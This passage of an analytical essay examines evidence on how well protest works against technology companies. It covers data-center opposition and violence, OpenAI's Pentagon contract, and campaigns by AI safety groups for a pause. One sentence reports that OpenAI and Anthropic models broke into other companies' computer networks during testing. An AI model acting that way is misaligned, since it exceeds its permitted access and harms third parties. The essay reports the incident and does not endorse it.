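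Even a fall of 0.4 percent would take $12 billion off the value of a company worth $3 trillion, as Microsoft has been. That is more than any contract in the table was worth, but it may not be enough to make executives concede. The fall is a loss on paper, and King and Soule followed prices for only five days after each protest, so they could not say whether the shares recovered. They also did not test whether the companies conceded anything. Shares fell less at companies that the Times had already covered heavily, presumably because investors learned less from the protest, and few companies get more coverage than Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Larger companies did somewhat worse than smaller ones with similar coverage, which would suggest bigger falls at these three, but that result did not hold in every version of the analysis.

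The method also can't measure the effect of a single protest. A typical company's return was almost 9 percentage points above or below the sample average, mostly for reasons unrelated to protest, so an effect of 1 point would be impossible to pick out in any one case. If Microsoft's shares fell in the week of a sit-in, we could conclude almost nothing about the sit-in's effect from the fall alone.

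### Extreme tactics and public support

Protesters who block roads or break windows may gain attention but lose support. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how protest tactics affect support for a movement, three of them registered in advance. The participants, 3,399 in total according to the Spanish-language psychology site Psyciencia, learned about protests by movements that included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups. Some protests were moderate, and others involved actions such as blocking highways or vandalizing property. Participants supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, whichever movement it was. The dilemma is that the same tactics can bring publicity and put pressure on institutions, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research.

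James Ozden, who has written about the effectiveness of protest, objected that the experiments leave out the main reason activists use extreme tactics, which is to reach more people. Everyone in the study had to read about the protest, whereas most people never hear about a peaceful march in ordinary life. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, argued that an extreme protest may gain less support per viewer but reach far more viewers. This is a good reason not to treat the experiments as a forecast, but a larger audience increases support only if the protest persuades more people than it puts off.

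Public support is also more useful against some targets than others. Most New Yorkers approved of Amazon's plans for Queens, and the company withdrew anyway. Google's Pentagon contract does not depend on a vote. But local officials decide on Flock's cameras and data centers, and voters can remove those officials, so alienating the public could damage a campaign on either issue. None of the experiments concerned a technology company, and all of them measured what people said shortly after reading a description.

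### Whether radicals help moderates

A movement's radical flank, the part that uses more extreme tactics than the rest, may help others who want the same thing even if it makes itself unpopular. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. In the climate experiment, everyone first read about a group called Climate Action Today. Some participants read that it organized peaceful marches and teach-ins, while others read that its members damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers separately varied the group's goal, which was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year.

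Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group that lobbied governments and held peaceful demonstrations. Average support for this group was 69.3 out of 100 among people who had first read about peaceful marches, and 73.2 among those who had read about stones and bottles. The animal rights experiment gave a similar result. Compared with the first group, the moderates seemed less radical, and participants identified with them more. The first group's goal did not affect support for the moderates in either experiment, which suggests that the public judges a movement's flank more by its tactics than by its goals.

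The moderates' gain was real but small. If we picked one person at random from each half of the climate experiment, the one who had read about the violent group would be more supportive of the moderates about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. In the animal rights experiment, the group that used extreme tactics lost about four times as much support as the moderate group gained. Support for the wider cause did not change in either experiment.

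Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that their design favored this result, because participants read about the two groups one after the other and could easily compare them. Outside an experiment, a movement's opponents may try to persuade people that the two groups are the same.

Other studies give the idea some support. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues had people read invented newspaper articles about protests against cuts to sustainable catering at a British university (485 participants) and against fracking in the United States (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the catering experiment, but in the fracking experiment it only lowered support for the radicals. People who already sympathized with the cause reacted more strongly. Surveys of 1,415 people in Britain examined a real protest, before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week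 disrupting London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Within two weeks, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with greater support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. The whole country could follow the news, so there was no unexposed comparison group. The protest was also disruptive but nonviolent.

For campaigns against technology companies, the experiments suggest at most that an arrest at a sit-in could make a petition look reasonable. At Microsoft, this effect might have made the investors who asked for better oversight easier to talk to than the protesters in the president's office. But the experiments were run on members of the public, and nobody has run one on executives.

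### Violence over data centers

Just before 1 a.m. on April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis City-County Council. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were at home, and neither was hurt. CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* and Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) both reported that a note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers". Gibson had backed a $500 million data center project by the developer Metrobloks in his district, a historically Black neighborhood where many residents opposed it. After the shooting, he said he still believed he had made the right decision.

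The council still approved the project on May 4, four weeks after the attack, according to the local public broadcaster WFYI (2026). In August the council voted 23 to 1 to pause new data center approvals through 2027, subject to approval by the city's development commission. WFYI reported that the vote followed months of protest over energy, water and noise, and that the pause exempted the three projects that had drawn the most opposition, including the one Gibson supported. There is little reason to think the attack caused the pause, since many towns have passed similar pauses without a shooting. Lansing, Michigan, for example, adopted a 182-day moratorium in July, three months after a developer withdrew its plan for a downtown data center (Michigan Public, *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium*, 2026).

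The shooting also did no visible harm to the wider cause. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 49 percent of American adults opposed new data centers in their area in February and March, and 61 percent did in June and July. The shooting happened between the two surveys, but so did much else, including a viral video about muddy water near a Meta construction site in Georgia, so the surveys can't show whether opposition would have risen more or less without the attack. Views of AI in general hardly changed over the same months, which suggests that people were reacting to the data centers rather than to AI itself.

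Heatmap, an energy news site, described the Indianapolis shooting as the third incident of its kind in 2026. In February, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man for threatening to kill a data center developer's employees, and in March a California company sued opponents who it said had suggested assassinating people involved in its project. After the shooting, a pro-industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, blamed the "heated and false language" of the industry's opponents, according to Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?* Responses like this could make a radical flank a burden for moderates, and some opponents made such blame easier. In a Facebook group against data centers, the top comment on a post about the shooting approved of the shooting and had almost 640 likes.

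Online threats remain a small part of the opposition to data centers. The Soufan Center, which studies extremism, monitored posts on the subject, mainly on X and Reddit, from July 2025 to July 2026. *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) counted hundreds of posts with threatening language, ranging from harassment to direct threats of violence. Most of the direct threats were to sabotage buildings and equipment, and a smaller share were against people, though the center had reported a rise in threats against individuals in May. One of its analysts told Heatmap that she expected more sabotage but no large increase in violence against people.

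Threats can drive officials from office without changing what gets built. Jennifer Zink, the treasurer of Saline Township, resigned in May 2026 and told a board meeting, "I can't take it anymore. The threats" (Miami Herald). By then the data center was well under construction.

### The campaigns nobody recorded

Famous campaigns can make protest look more effective than it is, because wins may get more coverage than losses. Suppose that activists run 100 campaigns and win ten. If reporters cover every win but only one loss in nine, the public record will contain ten of each, and protest will seem to work half the time instead of a tenth. The 13 rows in the table have this problem. So do the 43 disputes studied by Pi and colleagues, who looked for well-documented cases with a large impact. King and Soule could count only protests that The New York Times had covered.

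The apparent success of the campaign against Flock depends heavily on which communities are counted. A list of only the governments that dropped their cameras makes the campaign look very successful, but they were under 5 percent of the communities Flock served. That percentage isn't the campaign's success rate either, because many of the other communities probably had no organized opposition. Calculating the rate would require a list of the towns where residents objected and lost, and nobody has published one.

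Unreported failures can also make disruption look less effective than it is. The press covers an occupation of an executive's office even if it fails, but usually covers a polite petition only if it succeeds. The public record therefore includes disruptive protests that failed, such as the Nimbus sit-ins, and quieter campaigns that succeeded, such as the 14 speakers who persuaded Davidson County to drop Flock, but it omits most of the quieter campaigns that failed. Three staff petitions against Amazon's Israeli business might have gone unreported if an organizer had not mentioned them in an interview about a fourth.

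Some successes also go unrecorded, because a company that expects opposition may never propose a project, or may turn down a contract before its staff hear of it.

The cases also influenced one another, so they provide less evidence than 13 independent cases would. Google was a target in five of them. After Maven, it closed many of the forums its employees had used to organize, and Israeli officials wrote the Nimbus contract partly to withstand the kind of pressure that had worked in 2018. A tactic that failed in 2024 might have succeeded against a company that had never faced it before.

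Researchers could avoid much of this by choosing cases before they know the results. They could list every data center application filed in one state in one year, find out which drew protests and of what kind, and then record which went ahead.

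## What carries over to protests at frontier AI developers

Several groups now protest at the offices of frontier AI developers. PauseAI wants a halt to frontier development under binding international rules and forbids its members to break the law. Stop the AI Race asks chief executives to promise a pause if every other major developer pauses too. One of its organizers, Michael Trazzi, spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in 2025. Stop AI, which has taken direct action at OpenAI, opposes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Two newer groups worry more about present harms. In *Let People Control AI*, Pull The Plug objects to misinformation, surveillance and data centers, and calls for citizens' assemblies with legal power over AI. Climate, civil rights and labor organizers launched Irreplaceable in the United States in August 2026. It wants federal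 legislation and a freeze on AI development.

AI protests draw small crowds, though those in London have grown. A PauseAI protest there drew a few dozen people in the summer of 2025, and PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 at a joint march in February 2026. PauseAI's rally on November 21 drew around 1,000 people according to Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026), but only hundreds according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Crowds are smaller in San Francisco, where several AI developers have offices. Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) reported dozens of marchers in March, although the organizers' event page lists 189. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reported about two dozen people in September. In October,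 about two dozen came to OpenAI's office during a walkout that Irreplaceable organized across 50 American cities, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Even at 1,000 people, the London rally was about a twentieth the size of Google's 2018 staff walkout.

### Staff who share the protesters' fears

Frontier developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers, so a few dozen resignations could hurt a developer more than a protest by 1,000 people outside its office. Some of these researchers also publicly agree with the protesters about the danger. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that campaigners went to Downing Street in September after Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, warned of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade.

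A researcher who fears AI but still works at Anthropic has presumably decided that the company is safer with them inside it, so their fear doesn't make them likely to strike. The Maven organizers had an easier task, because their colleagues could refuse one project and keep their jobs.

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, which also weakens the threat of a strike. If 100 programmers stopped work, their employer could give many of their tasks to its own models, which Google could not do in 2018. The employer would have more trouble replacing the researchers who choose which experiments to run and judge whether the results are right. Protesters would need to persuade fewer people than the Maven organizers did, but each person they persuaded would have more to give up. The researchers' influence may not last, because the developers are trying to automate their work too.

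Stop the AI Race has appealed directly to staff, with Trazzi inviting employees to join a march from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to City Hall. The group wanted the mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in San Francisco. The city would have little power to block development. It had trouble regulating commuter buses, and developers could move their work elsewhere. Much of the computing already happens in other states.

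### Sites and neighbors

Residents have stopped dozens of data centers, and AI developers need ever more computing to train larger models. Some safety campaigners have allied with opponents of these projects. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* include Stop the AI Race, Food & Water Watch and National Nurses United, and a protest sign outside OpenAI in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers."

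Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the same mixture at the February march in London. Marchers often mentioned data centers and water, illustrators complained that AI companies were taking their work, and one man with a degree in computational intelligence was worried about extinction. People with such different worries can march together because they don't have to agree on what would satisfy them.

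Most neighbors of a proposed data center would be content if the developer moved it, and some would accept quieter equipment and a cooling system that used little water. None of these changes would help someone who fears the AI models the data center will train. A zoning board can consider noise and traffic, but it normally has no authority over the safety of AI models.

Local refusals could still slow AI somewhat by making computing scarcer. The shortage would also affect ordinary websites and business software, which run in data centers too, and the richest AI developers would probably be the last to run short. An alliance with neighbors may also make safety groups somewhat less credible. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works at an AI startup, raised this problem in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Nguyen thought people with a poor understanding of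 AI would overwhelm such an alliance, and gave the argument over data centers' water use as an example.

### The backlash over OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

The closest test of whether customers can change a frontier developer's behavior came in early 2026. On February 27, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products. Hours later, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems.

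OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three uses the company would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract permitted "all lawful purposes" and barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI argued that technical safeguards would enforce its limits, because the models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and staff involved.

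Many customers were not reassured. The backlash included a boycott and a resignation, and Anthropic's Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's store. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance in the US* (2026) reported, based on data from the research firm Sensor Tower, that people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate. That may still have been a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day, about four in 1,000 did so that day.

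OpenAI responded within three days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Capacity's *OpenAI CEO updates ‘opportunistic and sloppy’ Pentagon AI deal* (2026). On March 2 the company published new wording that prohibited intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data the government had bought. It added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, noted that Altman had announced no change on autonomous weapons.

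The day after OpenAI published the new language, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed to it but not signed it. OpenAI had released only parts of the contract, and The Intercept (2026) complained that the company's "muddled messaging" had raised further questions about what it would do for the government.

OpenAI kept the contract. The dispute revived in September, when the Pentagon released papers in a public records lawsuit. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in them calling for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would rarely turn down a military request. Both sides had signed a separate document on February 6 indicating that OpenAI had accepted the version with this clause. OpenAI said that the version was an early draft, that it had rejected the clause, and that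 the final contract did not include it. A government lawyer confirmed that the papers were final, then hours later told Biddle to disregard the confirmation. The version with the clause predates the March changes, so it can't show whether the surveillance wording ever took effect.

OpenAI has since moved closer to the military. In November it hired Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary. *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the hire as part of a trend toward defense projects.

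Customers and critics very probably caused the March changes, since OpenAI had defended the original terms only two days earlier. But OpenAI gave up little. It had already promised to prevent mass domestic surveillance, and it said the Pentagon considered such surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. OpenAI announced no change to the terms on weapons, where a stricter rule might have constrained the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also gave up little in most of their concessions.

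A boycott is also less suited to winning a pause. People angry about the Pentagon deal could switch to Claude, whose maker had refused similar terms. But all the leading developers are building more powerful models, so someone who wants all frontier development to stop would only move money between them by switching.

### What a leak would have to prove

Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit after journalists showed that the unit was breaking Microsoft's terms of service. The nearest equivalent at an AI developer would be records of the company breaking its published safety rules, for example by releasing a model that had failed a required test. A protest over such a breach would be more likely to succeed if the company could fix it without losing too much, for example by withdrawing that one model.

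Warnings of extinction don't meet this standard. Protesters quote them because they come from inside the industry, but they are predictions, usually made in public. Accidents come closer to meeting it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, cited these incidents to question whether AI developers were fit to help the Pentagon build safeguards. Still, a company that reports its own accident can present the report as evidence that its testing works. The same accident would do the company far more damage if leaked messages showed that managers had known of the danger and gone ahead.

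Employees are the most likely source of such messages. A protest that makes one engineer more willing to talk to a journalist, as may have happened at Microsoft, could achieve more than a much larger march. Contracts that stop former staff from criticizing a developer are therefore a reasonable target for safety groups, even though lifting those restrictions would not slow AI. One example is the lifetime ban that Google DeepMind agreed not to enforce in Britain.

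### Asking a company to stop its main work

Earlier campaigns asked Google to drop one contract or Amazon to give up one campus. A frontier developer that stopped its main work could lose its customers, researchers and investors to rivals that continued. In Luders's terms, the concession cost is enormous, and no protest at a frontier developer so far has imposed a comparable disruption cost.

Substitution by rival companies is also a bigger problem for protesters at AI developers than it was for Google's engineers. The engineers could at least stop contributing to Maven themselves, even though other companies continued it. People who fear that AI will kill everyone gain much less if one company stops, because a rival's model would endanger them just as much. Narrower demands avoid some of these problems.

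| Demand | Cost to a developer that agrees | Effect if rivals refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Drop one contract | One customer's business | A rival may take the contract |
| Allow outside testing before release | Staff time, some secrecy, possible delays | That developer's models still get tested |
| Promise to pause if all others do | Very little until the others agree | No pause |
| Pause alone | Most of its future business | Rivals continue |

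Outside testing is the easiest of the safety demands to win, and it is useful even if only one company agrees. Governments have already begun to support it without a mass movement. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited researchers from leading developers to evaluate models, and the publication Transformer counts it among the successes of insider influence. But a test alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a model. Protesters would also need the company to commit to holding back any model that fails, with someone outside the company deciding what counts as failure. Without that commitment, testing could help a developer look responsible while it continues as before.

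Stop the AI Race's conditional pause is meant to address the problem of rivals. It asks each chief executive to commit publicly to pausing if every other major lab credibly does the same, with independent auditors checking compliance. The demand also attracts people who would avoid a general protest. For example, the writer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired its "elegance" and would not have joined a march against AI as such.

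Stop The AI Race (2026) points to one apparent success. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, four months after the group demonstrated at DeepMind for one. Being open to a pause is weaker than promising one, and the timing alone doesn't show that the demonstration influenced him.

Protesters may find it easy to get the first developers to promise to pause if all their rivals do, and hard to get the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that a joint pause would cost each developer $4 billion in delayed sales, pausing alone would cost $20 billion, and continued protest would cost $1 billion. No developer would pause alone. But a developer that sees only a 10 percent chance of all its rivals agreeing would expect the promise to cost $400 million, which is less than the protest would cost. Above a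 25 percent chance, signing would cost more than the protest. The last company to sign would start the pause and face the full $4 billion.

Early signatures are therefore weak evidence that a pause is near. They could still help, because a chief executive who has endorsed a joint pause would find it awkward to lobby against a law imposing one. The example also leaves out what executives would gain from a joint pause. If they believe that AI could kill them and their families, a pause is partly in their own interest, and they may accept losses that would otherwise deter them. Google's managers had no comparable reason to want to lose Maven.

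### Harrison's studies of other technologies

Developers don't have to agree to a pause if governments impose one. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* that governments can't hold back a general-purpose technology for long, since electricity and printing eventually spread everywhere. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) replied that these were the wrong comparisons because tinkerers developed many such inventions, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI while the United States and China compete. Harrison instead looked for technologies with commercial and strategic backing similar to AI's, whose opponents had similar fears.

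Harrison spent two to four hours on each case and estimated how much protest, including public advocacy such as open letters, had raised the probability of the outcome.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Faster British emissions cuts, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
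| Reagan's turn toward arms control, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed Reagan's turn | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden ending its nuclear weapons program, 1960s | 1–15 |
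| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

For example, if Europe's halt on modified crops would have had a 20 percent chance of happening without protests, Harrison's estimate implies a 50 to 70 percent chance with them. These estimates are judgments from reading the history, not calculations. SCoPEx scores high because its advisory committee put a test flight on hold about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people, published a letter against it. Kazakhstan scores low, even though protesters there forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, because American money and technical help also contributed greatly to disarmament.

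Harrison acknowledged having taken part in AI protests, and said that the research was shallow and that cause is hard to prove. Universities ran the two canceled experiments, and universities are probably more sensitive to public pressure than companies that have invested billions. CFC makers such as DuPont could profit from selling substitutes, but frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

Jobst Heitzig, a reader, pointed out that Harrison had originally calculated the effect of protest by subtracting the chance of each outcome without protest from 100 percent, as if protest had made the outcome certain. If a ban had a 40 percent chance without protests and a 60 percent chance with them, that method gives an effect of 60 percentage points when the true effect is 20. Harrison accepted the criticism and changed the definition.

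Mikhail Samin feared that activists would learn the wrong lessons from genetically modified crops and nuclear power. Samin argued that AI was different because companies might spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying and governments regard AI as vital to national competitiveness. Harrison answered that the stakes had been high before. A 2010 law extending the life of German nuclear plants was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to energy companies, but Germany closed the plants anyway. Reagan's national security advisers had also been reluctant to pursue arms control. Harrison conceded that AI might be more strategically important than any of these. Since that exchange, the AI industry has become more active in politics. Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups, launched in 2025 with more than $100 million.

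Another reader, Michael Dello, noted that people had used most of these technologies before restricting them, and that waiting until after deployment might be too late with AI. Harrison agreed, and thought genetically modified crops were the best comparison because they were profitable and Europe restricted them without a disaster happening first.

Selection may distort the results in both directions. One commenter suggested that the most successful protests get forgotten, because a technology nobody built looks in hindsight as if it would have failed anyway. But Harrison chose cases in which restraint happened, so the list can't show how often protesters tried and failed.

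Governments made the decisions in all of Harrison's cases except the two experiments. This offers some support for safety groups that want a law or a treaty, but very little for the hope that companies will stop voluntarily. Few politicians supported a pause in 2023, so Harrison thought protests were more likely to raise awareness than to win a pause. Protesters now have a few more allies, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants a national halt to data center construction.

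### Allies inside the labs

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, thinks AI safety needs a larger public movement. In a report quoted by Transformer, the group described existing advocacy as mostly "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy". It argued that social movements might suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, because they can press companies and politicians to be as cautious as the public wants. Cathy Rogers, a co-author, recommended using a variety of tactics, as the climate movement does, but pointed out that climate groups agree on the goal of slowing and reversing warming. Screenwriters, people who live near data centers and people worried about extinction have not agreed on a goal for AI.

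Rogers also thinks disruption can help. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads, with making home insulation a prominent issue, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Insulate Britain itself said its direct action had not achieved its goals. There is modest evidence that radicals help moderates in this way.

AI safety groups have an unusual reason to be cautious, because they need some of the people who work for the companies they protest against. Safety researchers inside the labs have won large amounts of computing power for their work. If managers and colleagues associate these researchers with people who block doors, the researchers may lose influence, and some may stop sympathizing with the protesters. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, has warned that popular campaigning ties reasonable safety organizations to "perceived crackpot protesters".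 In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, but employees who had just been through a lockdown may have cared little about the differences between the groups.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US replies that campaigners should not trust the industry or let it control the story. De Simone says safety advocates who divide AI companies into good and bad ones overlook that they are all in the same race. The inside game's victories have also been fragile. President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's order on AI, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act. Protesters may have little reason to hold back for the sake of allies inside a lab who can't slow it down.

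Trazzi's objection is practical. He had found a small, brief PauseAI protest frustrating and thought companies would respond only to people who came back every day and were "actually being annoying". His hunger strike applied persistent pressure without stopping anyone from working. Repeated lawful marches with a demand that employees could sign themselves, such as a conditional pause, also do this.

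Blocking an entrance is harder to justify, given the record so far. A blockade at an AI lab would probably disrupt work about as little as the San Francisco bus blockades did. Any benefit would have to come from publicity, and it would have to outweigh the goodwill lost among the lab's researchers. Safety groups could get some idea of that loss by asking the researchers, some of whom they already know.
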